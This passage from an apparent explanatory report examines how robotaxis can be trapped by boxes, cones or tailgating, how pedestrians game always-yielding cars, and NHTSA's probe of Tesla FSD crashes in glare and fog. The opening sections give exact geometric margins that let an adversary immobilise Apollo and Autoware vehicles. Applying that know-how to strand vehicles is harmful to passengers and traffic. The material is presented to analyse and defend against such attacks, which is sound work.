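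In a narrow urban lane of 2.7 metres, Apollo calculates that boxes right at the edges leave a width of 1.9 metres, too little for a car 2.11 metres wide. The car would actually have almost 30 centimetres to spare on each side. The flaw is fairly limited, because it requires a lane narrower than 2.91 metres and boxes within about 10 centimetres of the lane.

Autoware's margin is 1.2 metres, which makes the attack much easier. In the same narrow lane, the boxes can be more than 80 centimetres outside the edges, and the attack works on single-lane roads up to 4.35 metres wide. In a simulation of the complete driving system, the car stopped about ten metres before the boxes and was still there 30 minutes later, because nothing in the code would have made it move again.

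The lane-change flaw also comes from a fixed distance. Apollo treats a nearby car as occupying the target lane if any part of it is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. But where lanes are 3.55 metres wide, a 2.11-metre-wide car in the middle of the adjacent lane meets this condition, because its near side is 3.55 − 1.055 = 2.495 metres from the target lane's centre. An adversary can therefore keep the automated vehicle from changing lanes by following it closely in the same lane.

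At a stop sign, Apollo waits for vehicles and bicycles that arrived earlier, including any within five metres of a lane's centre. Two bicycles parked beside the road were enough to keep it waiting despite all its time limits.

Wan and colleagues also tested the box attack outside simulation. They manually drove a Lincoln MKZ along a 3.5-metre lane marked out in a car park, past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin, then ran Autoware on the recorded LiDAR data. Autoware detected both objects correctly and produced a stop decision in every frame. The test confirms the stop decision on real sensor data, although the software was not controlling the car.

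The researchers tested no commercial robotaxi, so these distances may not apply to Waymo. Their evidence about Waymo is a passenger's video of a car stuck for more than ten minutes near cones that did not block the road. The car's screen showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspected the planner, but the cause is not public.

### Tighter margins and their risks

Only one of the nine flaws, in which a box stops Apollo from using another lane, looks like an ordinary programming mistake that a patch could fix. The other eight result from cautious settings or cautious guesses about what others will do. Engineers could make the settings less cautious, but Wan and colleagues warn that the current values may already be tuned for safety.

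A smaller roadside margin gives the car less room for error if a box is wider than it looked or a child runs out from behind the box. Shortening the five-metre limit at a stop sign would exclude the parked bicycles, but could also exclude a cyclist waiting at the kerb for a turn to go.

Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink as the car slows. A car that needs 15 metres to brake from 30 mph needs only about 40 centimetres from 5 mph, so it could creep between the boxes with much less risk than at normal speed. An adversary could still delay the car but not immobilise it. The margin would also have to account for road conditions and the car's size, and they leave its design to future work.

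They also propose detecting suspicious arrangements, such as boxes on both sides of a narrow lane. But rubbish can end up in the same places by chance. Detection alone also does not get the car moving, so it would have to trigger another response, such as a request for human help.

Unnecessary stops can also cause collisions. In October 2020, a Waymo minivan with a safety driver braked for no apparent reason on a road in Chandler, Arizona, and a pickup travelling at 45 mph swerved and clipped it, according to Phoenix New Times' *Angry Residents, Abrupt Stops*. Nobody was hurt. The same kind of stop could be far more dangerous if an adversary chose where it happened, such as at a motorway exit.

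### Remote help, other routes and the police

None of these repairs would have freed the cars in Denver, where the obstacles physically blocked them. A remote employee can tell a car that a cone does not mark roadworks, but cannot lift the cone or move a Corolla. Waymo's support staff may view live video in urgent cases, according to Police1, which cites the company's support page. In the video discussed by Wan and colleagues, the car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside team finally had to come. Remote assistance also becomes harder when many cars stall at once, for instance in a power cut.

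Rerouting works best before a car is surrounded. Once one car has met a hostile crowd, the operator can send the rest of the fleet down other streets, which might have kept the second and third Waymos out of the Marina District crowd. Rerouting is less useful against someone who follows the car. In the lane-change attack, the vehicle calculates a new route after each missed turn, but the adversary can stay behind it and repeat the attack.

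Software might also learn to recognise hostile intent. Someone who sets out cones, stays beside them and throws things at the car gives fairly clear evidence of it, and the cameras record the whole sequence. A single moment is much more ambiguous. A man standing in front of the car with his arms raised may be harassing the passenger, warning of a burst pipe or asking for help. The response should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Locking the doors or calling a remote employee does little harm if the man meant well, but driving at him could kill him.

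Police can remove people as well as objects, but only once they arrive. According to Motor1, officers in Austin made a group move away from a Waymo, but a woman who said one of the men had grabbed her phone and hurt her finger felt the officers did not take her complaint seriously.

Culprits are often easy to identify. In 2024 the San Francisco District Attorney charged one person with 17 counts of vandalism for slashing tyres over three days, and the cars' cameras had recorded all of it. The Denver police had photographs and video of the egg thrower and had traced his car to a company that leases vehicles to rideshare drivers.

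The 17 counts differed in that each alleged more than $400 of damage. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* reports that in 2025 prosecutors there brought four more counts against the man accused of putting a cone on a Waymo's sensors, whom they also accused of breaking parts of other cars. An attack that only makes a car wait gives prosecutors much less basis for a vandalism charge. However, Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones* reports a former US attorney for Colorado's view that cleaning bills probably meet the test for criminal mischief, though Denver's prosecutors had not adopted that view by early December.

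### Should a trapped car try to leave?

The argument for staying still is that a car moving towards a person may kill them, while a closed car gives its passengers some protection. If the software misjudges the situation, that person may be a bystander or someone trying to help. Jeff Hunley, who was riding in one of the Waymos attacked in Denver, said that he was "more shocked than scared" and felt safe inside. He doubted that the egg thrower had noticed him.

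Other passengers have had much less reason to feel safe. The woman in San Francisco could not make her car leave while two men harassed her. In August 2025, according to the complaint reported by CBS News, a man who was later charged stamped on the windscreen of a Waymo until it caved in, with a passenger inside. A human driver could have tried to get away, but a passenger in a driverless car cannot drive it, and getting out means stepping out beside the attacker.

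Under the earlier decision rule, an attack on the passengers makes waiting more dangerous but does not automatically justify driving forwards. If staying carries a one in 1,000 risk of serious injury to the passenger, and driving forwards carries a one in 100 risk of seriously injuring the man in front, staying is still the better choice. If the road behind is empty and reversing carries a risk of only one in 10,000, the car should reverse.

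Cones placed behind the car prevent it from reversing only if the software treats them as solid or as signs of danger. A plastic cone placed on tarmac the car drove over seconds earlier is unlikely to mark a trench. If nobody is near its path, the car could push the cone aside at walking pace. This exception would need strict limits, because road workers and police also put down cones behind passing traffic, and the person who placed the cone may step back into the car's path. It would not help against a crowd surrounding the car or an attacker with a second car.

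## Pedestrians who learn that the vehicle always yields

A pedestrian who steps in front of a robotaxi to save a few seconds is making a reasonable choice and, unlike the man with the cones in Denver, is not trying to trap the car. But if everyone on a busy street learns that the car will stop, their combined choices can delay it for as long as he did.

### The crosswalk game

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The table shows a version with invented payoffs in seconds. The first number in each cell is the pedestrian's gain or loss, and the second is the car passengers'.

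| | Car stops | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | +5, −5 | −4,995, −5,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

Crossing first saves the pedestrian *T* = 5 seconds, and being hit costs as much as losing *C* = 5,000 seconds. If the car fails to stop with probability *p*, crossing is worthwhile when

$$T - pC > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{T}{C} = \frac{5}{5{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

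A human driver may be drunk or distracted. If that makes the probability *p* that the car fails to stop 1 per cent, the pedestrian loses 45 seconds on average by crossing, and so waits. For a car that always stops, *p* is zero and crossing is the better choice, however serious a collision would be. A player normally wins at chicken by convincing the other that he won't swerve, but the makers of such a car have announced in advance that it will always yield.

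Millard-Ball adds the condition that the car must have enough distance to brake. At 30 mph it cannot stop for someone who steps out ten metres ahead, whatever its policy. Pedestrians also have to recognise the car as automated. If all cars look alike and human drivers fail to stop 2 per cent of the time, the average risk that a car fails to stop falls to 0.1 per cent only when 95 per cent of the traffic is automated. Today's robotaxis are much easier to pick out because they have sensors on their roofs.

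### How busy a street must be before the car freezes

*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) describes how a vehicle that yields to everyone could make no progress in a busy area once people take advantage of it. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

The delay depends heavily on the number of people. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random at a rate of *λ* per second, all of them cross at once, and the car needs a clear gap of *τ* seconds to get through. Its average wait is

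$$W = \frac{e^{\lambda\tau} - 1}{\lambda} - \tau$$

With a gap of five seconds, this gives the following delays at each crossing point.

| Pedestrians per minute | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s |
| 6 | 1.5 s |
| 20 | 8 s |
| 30 | 17 s |
| 60 | 142 s |

A car that always yields to pedestrians loses almost no time on a quiet street but could be stopped for minutes outside a railway station. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball comparing such a trip to driving along a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children".

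### Sequential Chicken

The table above covers a single decision, but pedestrians and cars adjust to each other as they approach. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) introduced Sequential Chicken, a model of the whole approach.

The car is *y* squares and the pedestrian *x* squares from the point where their paths cross. On each turn, both choose at the same moment to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Each aims to arrive early, so each is penalized for time lost by slowing down. If both are on the last two squares at once, both receive a much larger penalty, *U_crash*, also expressed in seconds. Neither can swerve or stop completely, and they can signal only through their speed.

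The value of a position depends on the positions that can follow it:

$$V(y, x) = \underset{a,\,b \,\in\, \{1, 2\}}{\operatorname{Nash}}\; V(y - a,\; x - b)$$

Here *a* is the number of squares the car moves on this turn and *b* is the number the pedestrian moves, which gives four possible next positions. "Nash" is the payoff each player can expect at the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The players always move forwards, so a program can start at the conflict point, where the outcomes are known, and work backwards.

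When both players are two squares away, they collide because every combination of moves puts them both on the last two squares. At three squares each, they collide if both go fast. If both go slow, they reach the two-square position and collide on the next turn. They pass safely only if one slows and the other does not. Since they cannot agree on which one slows, each should slow with a probability of about one half. The program uses the resulting value of the three-square position to evaluate positions farther away.

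Far from the conflict point, each player has little reason to slow down. The probability of yielding rises as they approach but never reaches certainty. Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, the best strategy for both sides must include some chance of a collision. Without that chance, the car poses no threat and the pedestrian has no reason to give way.

### Twenty-seven pedestrians and a very slow car

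In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested the model with a real automated vehicle, a small one-seater based on a mobility scooter. They asked 27 volunteers to cross its path 20 times each. Every half second, if the vehicle and the volunteer were on course to meet, the vehicle drew either full or half speed from its equilibrium strategy.

The researchers limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second, less than half a mile per hour, so that it would not hit anyone. To match this, the volunteers had to place one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their normal walking speed. A safety passenger held a "dead man's handle" that cut the motors when released. This precaution was important because the team had removed pedestrians from the depth images that the software normally uses to avoid obstacles. The passenger made three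 emergency stops, and the volunteers involved said they had been testing him deliberately.

Of 5,773 data points, 572 were real conflicts, in which the pedestrian and the vehicle would otherwise have arrived together. The pedestrian went first in 57 per cent of these and the vehicle in 43 per cent. The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and farther away after each loss, so these shares do not predict who would go first on a street. The pattern of yielding is more informative. Hardly anyone had yielded at four metres from the conflict point and almost everyone had by the time they reached it, as the model predicts. The model fits less well in the last metre, where it predicts that pedestrians yield about half the time, but nearly all of them did.

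The model fitted best with a collision cost of three seconds. The vehicle's strategy used 100 seconds, based on earlier studies. Taken literally, three seconds would mean that a pedestrian who could save one second would accept a one-in-three chance of being hit. Soni and Fox expected the figure for real traffic to be more like millions of seconds.

They offer several explanations. A collision at this speed would hardly hurt, and the volunteers knew that someone would intervene. The model also assigns the same cost to a near miss as to contact, so the three seconds may partly measure the discomfort of having a vehicle come too close. Earlier results also suggest that the setting matters. Camara and Fox report a cost of about three seconds when pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, but a nearly infinite one in virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit the participant.

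The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a vehicle that sometimes does not yield, and roughly how their yielding changes with distance. It cannot show how large a threat would be needed on a road. Because no comparison group faced a vehicle that always yielded, it also does not measure how much time the strategy saved.

### Making bullying unprofitable

A vehicle can also discourage people without threatening to hit them, by wasting their time later. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this to other drivers. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower chooses the best response to it. If *π_A* is the leader's strategy, *M*(*π_A*) the follower's best response, and *V_A* and *V_B* their rewards, the punishment strategy is

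$$\underset{\pi_A:\; V_B(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \le \theta}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; V_A(\pi_A, M(\pi_A))$$

The leader maximizes its own reward while keeping the follower's reward at or below *θ*. The cap limits how much the leader loses by punishing the follower, and it avoids extremes such as blocking the follower forever.

The test was an online game in which a participant and a virtual automated car met at a one-lane bridge. The car nearer the bridge had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds, earning 13 cents per round minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross. In the control group, the automated car always backed off if the participant pushed in. In the other group, it also backed off, but in the next round it drove onto the bridge and stayed there until the participant could earn no more than two cents.

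About 15 per cent of participants in each group never pushed in. All 16 control participants who pushed in did so more than once, while 14 of the 31 who pushed in and faced punishment stopped after the first time. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.0016). One participant wrote that the car "went agonizingly slow" in the next round and cancelled the gain from pushing in.

The other 17 pushed in again at least once, but most of the group stopped after a few punishments. The car also sounded its horn when a participant bullied it and throughout each punishment round, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay. Cooper and colleagues found in informal trials that people did not understand the car's behaviour without the horn.

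Punishment would be harder on a real road, because the car has to meet the same driver again and recognise him. In the simplified version of the game that the researchers used to compute the strategy, going first earned a participant about two cents more than waiting, and a punishment round cost him at least eight, so pushing in becomes profitable again if fewer than about one offence in four leads to punishment. A fleet could perhaps recognise drivers by their number plates, but pedestrians have none, and Camara and Fox note that models of individual pedestrians would raise problems under data protection law. A car that punishes a driver by moving slowly on a bridge also delays everyone queuing behind him.

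### Do people behave differently around driverless cars?

The bridge game shows that people who are paid to be quick will exploit a car that always gives way. Evidence from real streets is more mixed. Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, observed 330 people around automated shuttle pods in a shared space in London. Some began crossing boldly but then became less confident, and people who met a pod along the path mostly gave way to it. Hulse found no undue risk-taking and some signs of discomfort. In a separate survey of 267 people, respondents did not consider pedestrians less vulnerable around automated vehicles.

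That result counts against the prediction, but only in the short term, as Hulse acknowledges. Even in the bridge game, participants usually needed a few rounds to discover that the car would back off, and few Londoners can have met a shuttle pod often enough to learn how it behaves. The vehicles' novelty limits much of this research. In *Ghost Driver*, by Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016), 67 people met a car whose driver was hidden inside a seat costume. This tested how they reacted to an apparently empty car, but not what they would do after a year of living among such cars. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary conditions in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, an experiment with 33 participants in a commercial robotaxi zone.

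For comparison, studies that Hulse reviews found that 60 to 65 per cent of pedestrians at unmarked crossing points do not wait for approaching human-driven vehicles either.

Deployed cars do not always yield. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, summarises a test by the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler, who in one week recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past while he was trying to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?* quotes a passage saying that the cars stopped for him about three times in ten, but that he could make one stop by darting into the street. One man's experience is a small sample, but if the pattern is general, the cars reward the wrong behaviour, because jumping out works better than waiting at the kerb.

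Waymo acknowledged room for improvement in how its cars interact with pedestrians. It has also made the cars more assertive, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Waymo says assertiveness helps its cars blend in and makes them more predictable.

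### The case against a deliberate risk of collision

A credible threat can deter pedestrians even if it is very small. If a pedestrian would give up ten million seconds, or about four months, to avoid a collision, a one in a million chance that the car will not stop outweighs a saving of five seconds. Human drivers already pose a far greater risk, so a fleet that used this strategy could still be safer than the traffic it replaced.

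However, some people will step out regardless, because they are children, cannot see the car or have never heard of the threat. Suppose a fleet has a million such encounters a day, 1 per cent of pedestrians step out anyway, and each of them has a one-in-a-million risk of being hit. The fleet would then hit someone about once every 100 days by design, and the victims would mostly be people whom the threat could never have deterred. Ordinary pedestrians also probably could not tell so small a risk from no risk, in which case the threat would cause collisions without changing behaviour.

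Camara and Fox, who helped develop the model, call deliberate crashes clearly undesirable and unethical. They warn that a death resulting from a deliberate programming decision might count as premeditated, and so as murder rather than manslaughter. The UK Law Commission has considered the model in its work on automated vehicles. Another objection is fairness, because a pedestrian has more to lose than the people in the car, and the car wins more often when the model includes this difference. Camara and Fox point out that, by the same logic, people would gain an advantage by buying heavier vehicles.

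### Intruding on personal space

Their alternative is to replace a rare, severe penalty with a frequent, mild one. A car that comes uncomfortably close gives a pedestrian a reason to let it pass, even if he is sure that it will stop. They calculate two distances:

$$d_{\text{crash}} = v t_c + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}, \qquad d_{\text{escape}} = v t_p + \frac{w v}{v_p}$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, *w* its width, *t_c* its reaction time, *μ* the grip of its tyres and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The pedestrian reacts in time *t_p* and walks at speed *v_p*. If the pedestrian is closer than the first distance, the car cannot stop in time. Beyond the second distance, the pedestrian can still get out of the car's way. Between the two, the pedestrian has to trust the car to stop. Camara and Fox found that, for a car moving at walking pace, this zone closely matches the "social" distance of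 1.2 to 3.6 metres that Edward Hall described in his 1966 study of personal space.

Intimidating a pedestrian becomes more dangerous as the car's speed rises. Suppose the car is two metres wide and reacts in 0.2 seconds on a dry road (*μ* = 0.7), and the pedestrian reacts in one second and walks at 1.4 metres per second. The zone in which he has to trust the car runs from about 0.4 to 3.4 metres at walking pace, and from about 16 to 33 metres at 30 mph. At walking pace, the car can make him uneasy by creeping forward and still stop within half a metre. If it tries to intimidate him at 30 mph, his life depends on its brakes and on perception software that, as earlier sections showed, can miss a pedestrian.

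This makes slow creeping the most defensible form of assertiveness, provided that the car always stops before contact. It remains legally uncertain, because Camara and Fox know of almost no precedent for machines that deliberately make members of the public uncomfortable. Its effect would also weaken with experience, because only discomfort deters a pedestrian who has learned that the car never touches anyone, and he may stop minding how close it gets.

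### Fines, fences and streets without cars

A city can change road users' incentives instead of changing how the car behaves. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled a cyclist who can ride across, dismount and walk, or wait. In the first version, the automated car always stops and the cyclist rides across. In a second version with a fine of 15 points, the cyclist waits and the car drives on.

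The fine alone does not produce that result. The cyclist originally scored 20 for riding across in front of a stopping car and 3 for waiting. The fine reduces the score for riding to 5, so he would still prefer to ride. Michieli and Badia also raised the score for waiting to 15. With the original scores, the fine would have to exceed 17 points. They assume that every offender pays the fine.

Even rare fines might deter pedestrians from making vehicles yield. If a pedestrian's time is worth 18 dollars an hour, saving five seconds is worth 2.5 cents, so a 50-dollar fine would deter a purely rational pedestrian who expected to pay it more than once in 2,000 crossings. Robotaxi cameras could make detection much more likely than that, but this would require constant surveillance of people on foot. Fines would also be unjust at a crosswalk where the pedestrian has priority.

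Millard-Ball considers two physical remedies. Cities could remove crosswalks and put up fences to keep traffic moving, or they could create more pedestrian streets and have cars drop passengers at the edge of the area. *Pedestrians and cyclists perceptions of and behavioral responses to driverless cars* (2024) also favours proven street designs to make these encounters safer. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes another possibility from Millard-Ball's paper, in which passengers tire of the delays and return to cars with human drivers, whom pedestrians still fear.

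Delay rises steeply with the number of pedestrians, so a city needs these measures only at its busiest crossings. Elsewhere, the car can yield every time and lose a second or two. A traffic light at a busy crossing would work only if people respected the signal for its own sake or expected a fine, because a red signal does not make it riskier to step in front of a car that always stops. On streets where they do neither, routing cars around the edge means a short walk for passengers, but it avoids crossings where a car could get through only by frightening pedestrians.

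## Sun glare, fog and dust in front of the cameras

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, is investigating crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software was in use in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The investigation includes some of the best-documented cases of weather and light misleading driving software. NHTSA is examining whether the software detected that its cameras were impaired and whether it warned the driver in time.

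### Nine crashes and a late warning

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system. In every crash under investigation, a human driver was responsible for watching the road and intervening. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 with four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

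On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The opening summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, with two "injury incidents", one injury and one death. This most likely means that one crash killed a person and another injured one. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) gives the same count. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters, reports one deadly crash and two others with injuries, perhaps because the fatal crash is one of the two injury incidents and was counted twice. NHTSA is analysing six more incidents that may be related.

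Tesla's cars have a degradation detection system meant to detect when the cameras' view deteriorates and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

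Tesla began work on an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so the true number of crashes may be higher than nine. The crash rate can't be calculated because nobody has published how far FSD drives in fog or glare.

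In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency says the drivers may not have known that the cameras were impaired, or may not have known that they had to intervene. It also lists public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they imply that the system is more capable than it is.

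Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

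### How glare removes detail

A camera pixel collects light during an exposure and outputs a number that rises with the amount of light, up to a maximum. If *L* is the brightness of a point in the scene, *t* the exposure time and *g* the camera's sensitivity, the pixel's value is

$$p = \min(p_{max},\; g\,t\,L)$$

If a white lorry and the sunset sky behind it are both brighter than the camera's sensor can record, their pixels have the same value and the lorry's outline disappears from the image. Software cannot recover the outline because the sensor never recorded the difference. A shorter exposure brings the sky back into range but makes the shaded road so dark that electronic noise hides objects on it. Many cameras therefore combine a short and a long exposure, which helps until the scene's range of brightness exceeds what the two can cover together.

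Glare also affects parts of the image away from the sun. Dust on the windscreen and reflections inside the lens scatter sunlight across the picture and add a roughly even veil of brightness *L_v*. The contrast between an object of brightness *L_o* and its background *L_b* then becomes

$$C = \frac{|L_o - L_b|}{L_b + L_v}$$

A dark car with a brightness of 100 on a road with a brightness of 200 has a contrast of 50 per cent. A veil of scattered light that adds 1,800 to both reduces the contrast to 5 per cent, although no pixel on the car is saturated.

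Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had solved this problem with "direct photon-counting". NHTSA's summary closing the first phase of the investigation records Tesla's claim that the technique eliminates the degradation from glare. The name suggests that the neural network receives raw sensor values instead of a processed picture. If so, the technique could preserve faint differences that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not restore detail in a saturated pixel or remove the veil. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that have it.

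### Fog with 50 metres' visibility

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and the camera, and scatter other light into it. Both effects make the object fade into the grey around it. In uniform fog its contrast falls exponentially with distance *d*:

$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-\beta d}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 50}{V} \approx \frac{3.91}{V}$$

Here *C*₀ is the contrast in clear air, *β* measures how dense the fog is, and *V* is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 2 per cent of the contrast remains. (Some weather services use 5 per cent, so the same stated visibility can describe a thinner fog.)

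A LiDAR pulse has to cross the fog twice. Its near-infrared light scatters about as strongly as visible light, because the droplets are larger than either wavelength. The share of the signal that survives is therefore

$$\frac{P_{fog}}{P_{clear}} = e^{-2\beta d}$$

Fog weakens automotive radar signals very little because the waves, about four millimetres long, are far larger than fog droplets. The table compares the three sensors in fog with 50 metres of visibility. Each figure is a percentage of the value in clear air at the same distance. The radar column assumes half a gram of water per cubic metre, which is typical of fog this thick.

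| Distance | Image contrast left | LiDAR signal left | Radar signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 46% | 21% | 99% |
| 20 m | 21% | 4.4% | 98% |
| 30 m | 10% | 0.9% | 97% |
| 40 m | 4.4% | 0.2% | 96% |
| 50 m | 2% | 0.04% | 95% |

LiDAR echoes also weaken with the square of the distance in any weather. A sensor that can just detect a large surface 200 metres away in clear air would detect it only up to about 26 metres in this fog. The droplets also send light back, and those closest to the sensor return the strongest echoes, which appear as false points a few metres ahead. A LiDAR that records only the strongest echo in each direction may register the fog and miss the car behind it. Recording several echoes per pulse and keeping the last one helps, as long as the car's echo is still above the noise.

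Airborne dust follows the same exponential law but can be much more local. A lorry on a dry verge can raise a cloud within a second while the road on either side of the cloud stays clear. Rain and snow usually scatter less light than thick fog, but they affect radar more. In heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour, a radar loses roughly a fifth of its signal on the round trip to an object 50 metres away. Wet snow caked on the radar's cover can block the signal altogether.

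### How fast a car can safely go

A car that cannot see beyond a distance *d* must be able to stop within it. With a reaction time *t_r* and braking at rate *a*, the stopping-distance formula from the previous section gives a highest safe speed of

$$v = a\left(\sqrt{t_r^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - t_r\right)$$

A car that takes one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 50 metres from a speed of up to 19.2 metres per second, or about 69 km/h. At 100 km/h, the same car would hit a stationary vehicle detected 50 metres ahead at about 81 km/h, because it would use more than half of that distance before it began to brake.

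The limit of 69 km/h is optimistic for software. A person needs a contrast of at least roughly 2 per cent to make out a large dark object, and an image model may need more. If the model needs 10 per cent, it will detect the object only within 29 metres, and the safe speed falls to 49 km/h. For a LiDAR with a range of 26 metres, the limit is about 46 km/h.

The safe speed also falls if a supervising driver has to take over. If the software detects nothing and the driver, who has been relying on it, notices a stopped car at 50 metres but needs two and a half seconds to understand the situation and brake, the safe speed is again about 49 km/h. A system can therefore keep its lane in fog while travelling far too fast for it or its driver to avoid an obstacle.

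### Detection tests in bad weather

A neural network may fail even when the sensor signal is still usable, particularly if it was trained on clear-weather data. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) added 27 kinds of disturbance, including simulated snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight, to three public datasets and tested 24 object detectors on them. Detectors that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images, while those that combined cameras with LiDAR were more robust. Simulated weather allows a fair comparison because every detector is tested on the same scenes with and without fog, but it simplifies how real droplets affect a sensor.

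Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022) recorded K-Radar, a set of 35,000 frames that includes real fog, rain and snow. They trained similar networks on LiDAR and on 4D radar, a newer type that measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. Radar was more robust in bad weather, which agrees with the fog table. However, its advantage in signal strength does not make it the better detector in clear conditions, where LiDAR captures an object's shape in much finer detail.

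Combining sensors helps only if the software relies on the right one. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020) drove more than 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe to record the data for *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*. Bad weather was still too rare in their recordings to train on, so they trained a fusion network on clear scenes and had it weight each sensor by the entropy of its data, which measures how much detail the data contain. A washed-out image has little detail and so counts for less. The method worked in fog and snow that were absent from its training data, but entropy is an imperfect guide because random noise or a cloud of false LiDAR points can also have high entropy.

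### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla removed the forward radar from its new cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone for FSD. Its engineers reportedly tried to dissuade Musk. In messages that Electrek published, he argued that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar.

The argument has some merit for the radar of that time, which measured distance and speed well but direction poorly. A metal bridge over the road and a stopped car under it could produce similar echoes. A vehicle that brakes for every such echo will stop needlessly, but one that filters them out will miss some stopped cars. When the camera shows a clear road and the radar detects an obstacle, the software has to rely on one of them, and in good light the camera is usually right.

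A small calculation shows when an extra sensor helps. If the camera and the radar make independent errors with standard deviations *σ_c* and *σ_r*, the best weighted average of their estimates has a standard deviation *σ* given by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_r^2}$$

A correctly weighted average of two sensors' readings never has a larger error than the better sensor alone. Suppose the camera locates an object to within one metre and the radar to within five. The best average has an error of 0.98 metres, which is barely better than the camera alone. If the software wrongly weights both equally, the error rises to about 2.5 metres. In clear weather, then, adding radar can improve the estimate only slightly but can make it much worse if the weights are wrong, which is essentially Musk's point.

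In fog the camera's error might grow to 20 metres. Weighting the camera and radar correctly would bring the combined error down to under 5 metres, but software that kept its clear-weather weights would still have an error of about 19 metres. The radar is most useful when the camera is impaired, but only if the software detects the impairment and adjusts the weights.

Those who favour several sensors rely mainly on independent failures. Glare blinds a camera but hardly affects radar, and it affects a LiDAR only if strong sunlight enters its receiver. A camera and a LiDAR are much less independent in fog, because the same droplets scatter the light that both of them use. If each misses 80 per cent of distant cars, both together may still miss 80 per cent. Adding a radar that misses 20 per cent independently would reduce this to 16 per cent. (Adversaries can attack several sensors together,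 as the section on false signals described, but weather affects each sensor according to its wavelength.)

Musk conceded to Electrek that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed when Tesla decided to remove radar from its cars. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, replies that imaging radar is now widely available. That weakens the case for leaving it out of new cars, but doesn't show that the radar Tesla removed would have prevented the nine crashes. The person killed was a pedestrian, and radar detects people less easily than vehicles because they reflect it weakly.

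Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek expects the document to show that radar detects hazards that cameras miss. Its contents are not public, so it is unclear how many cases it covers or under what conditions.

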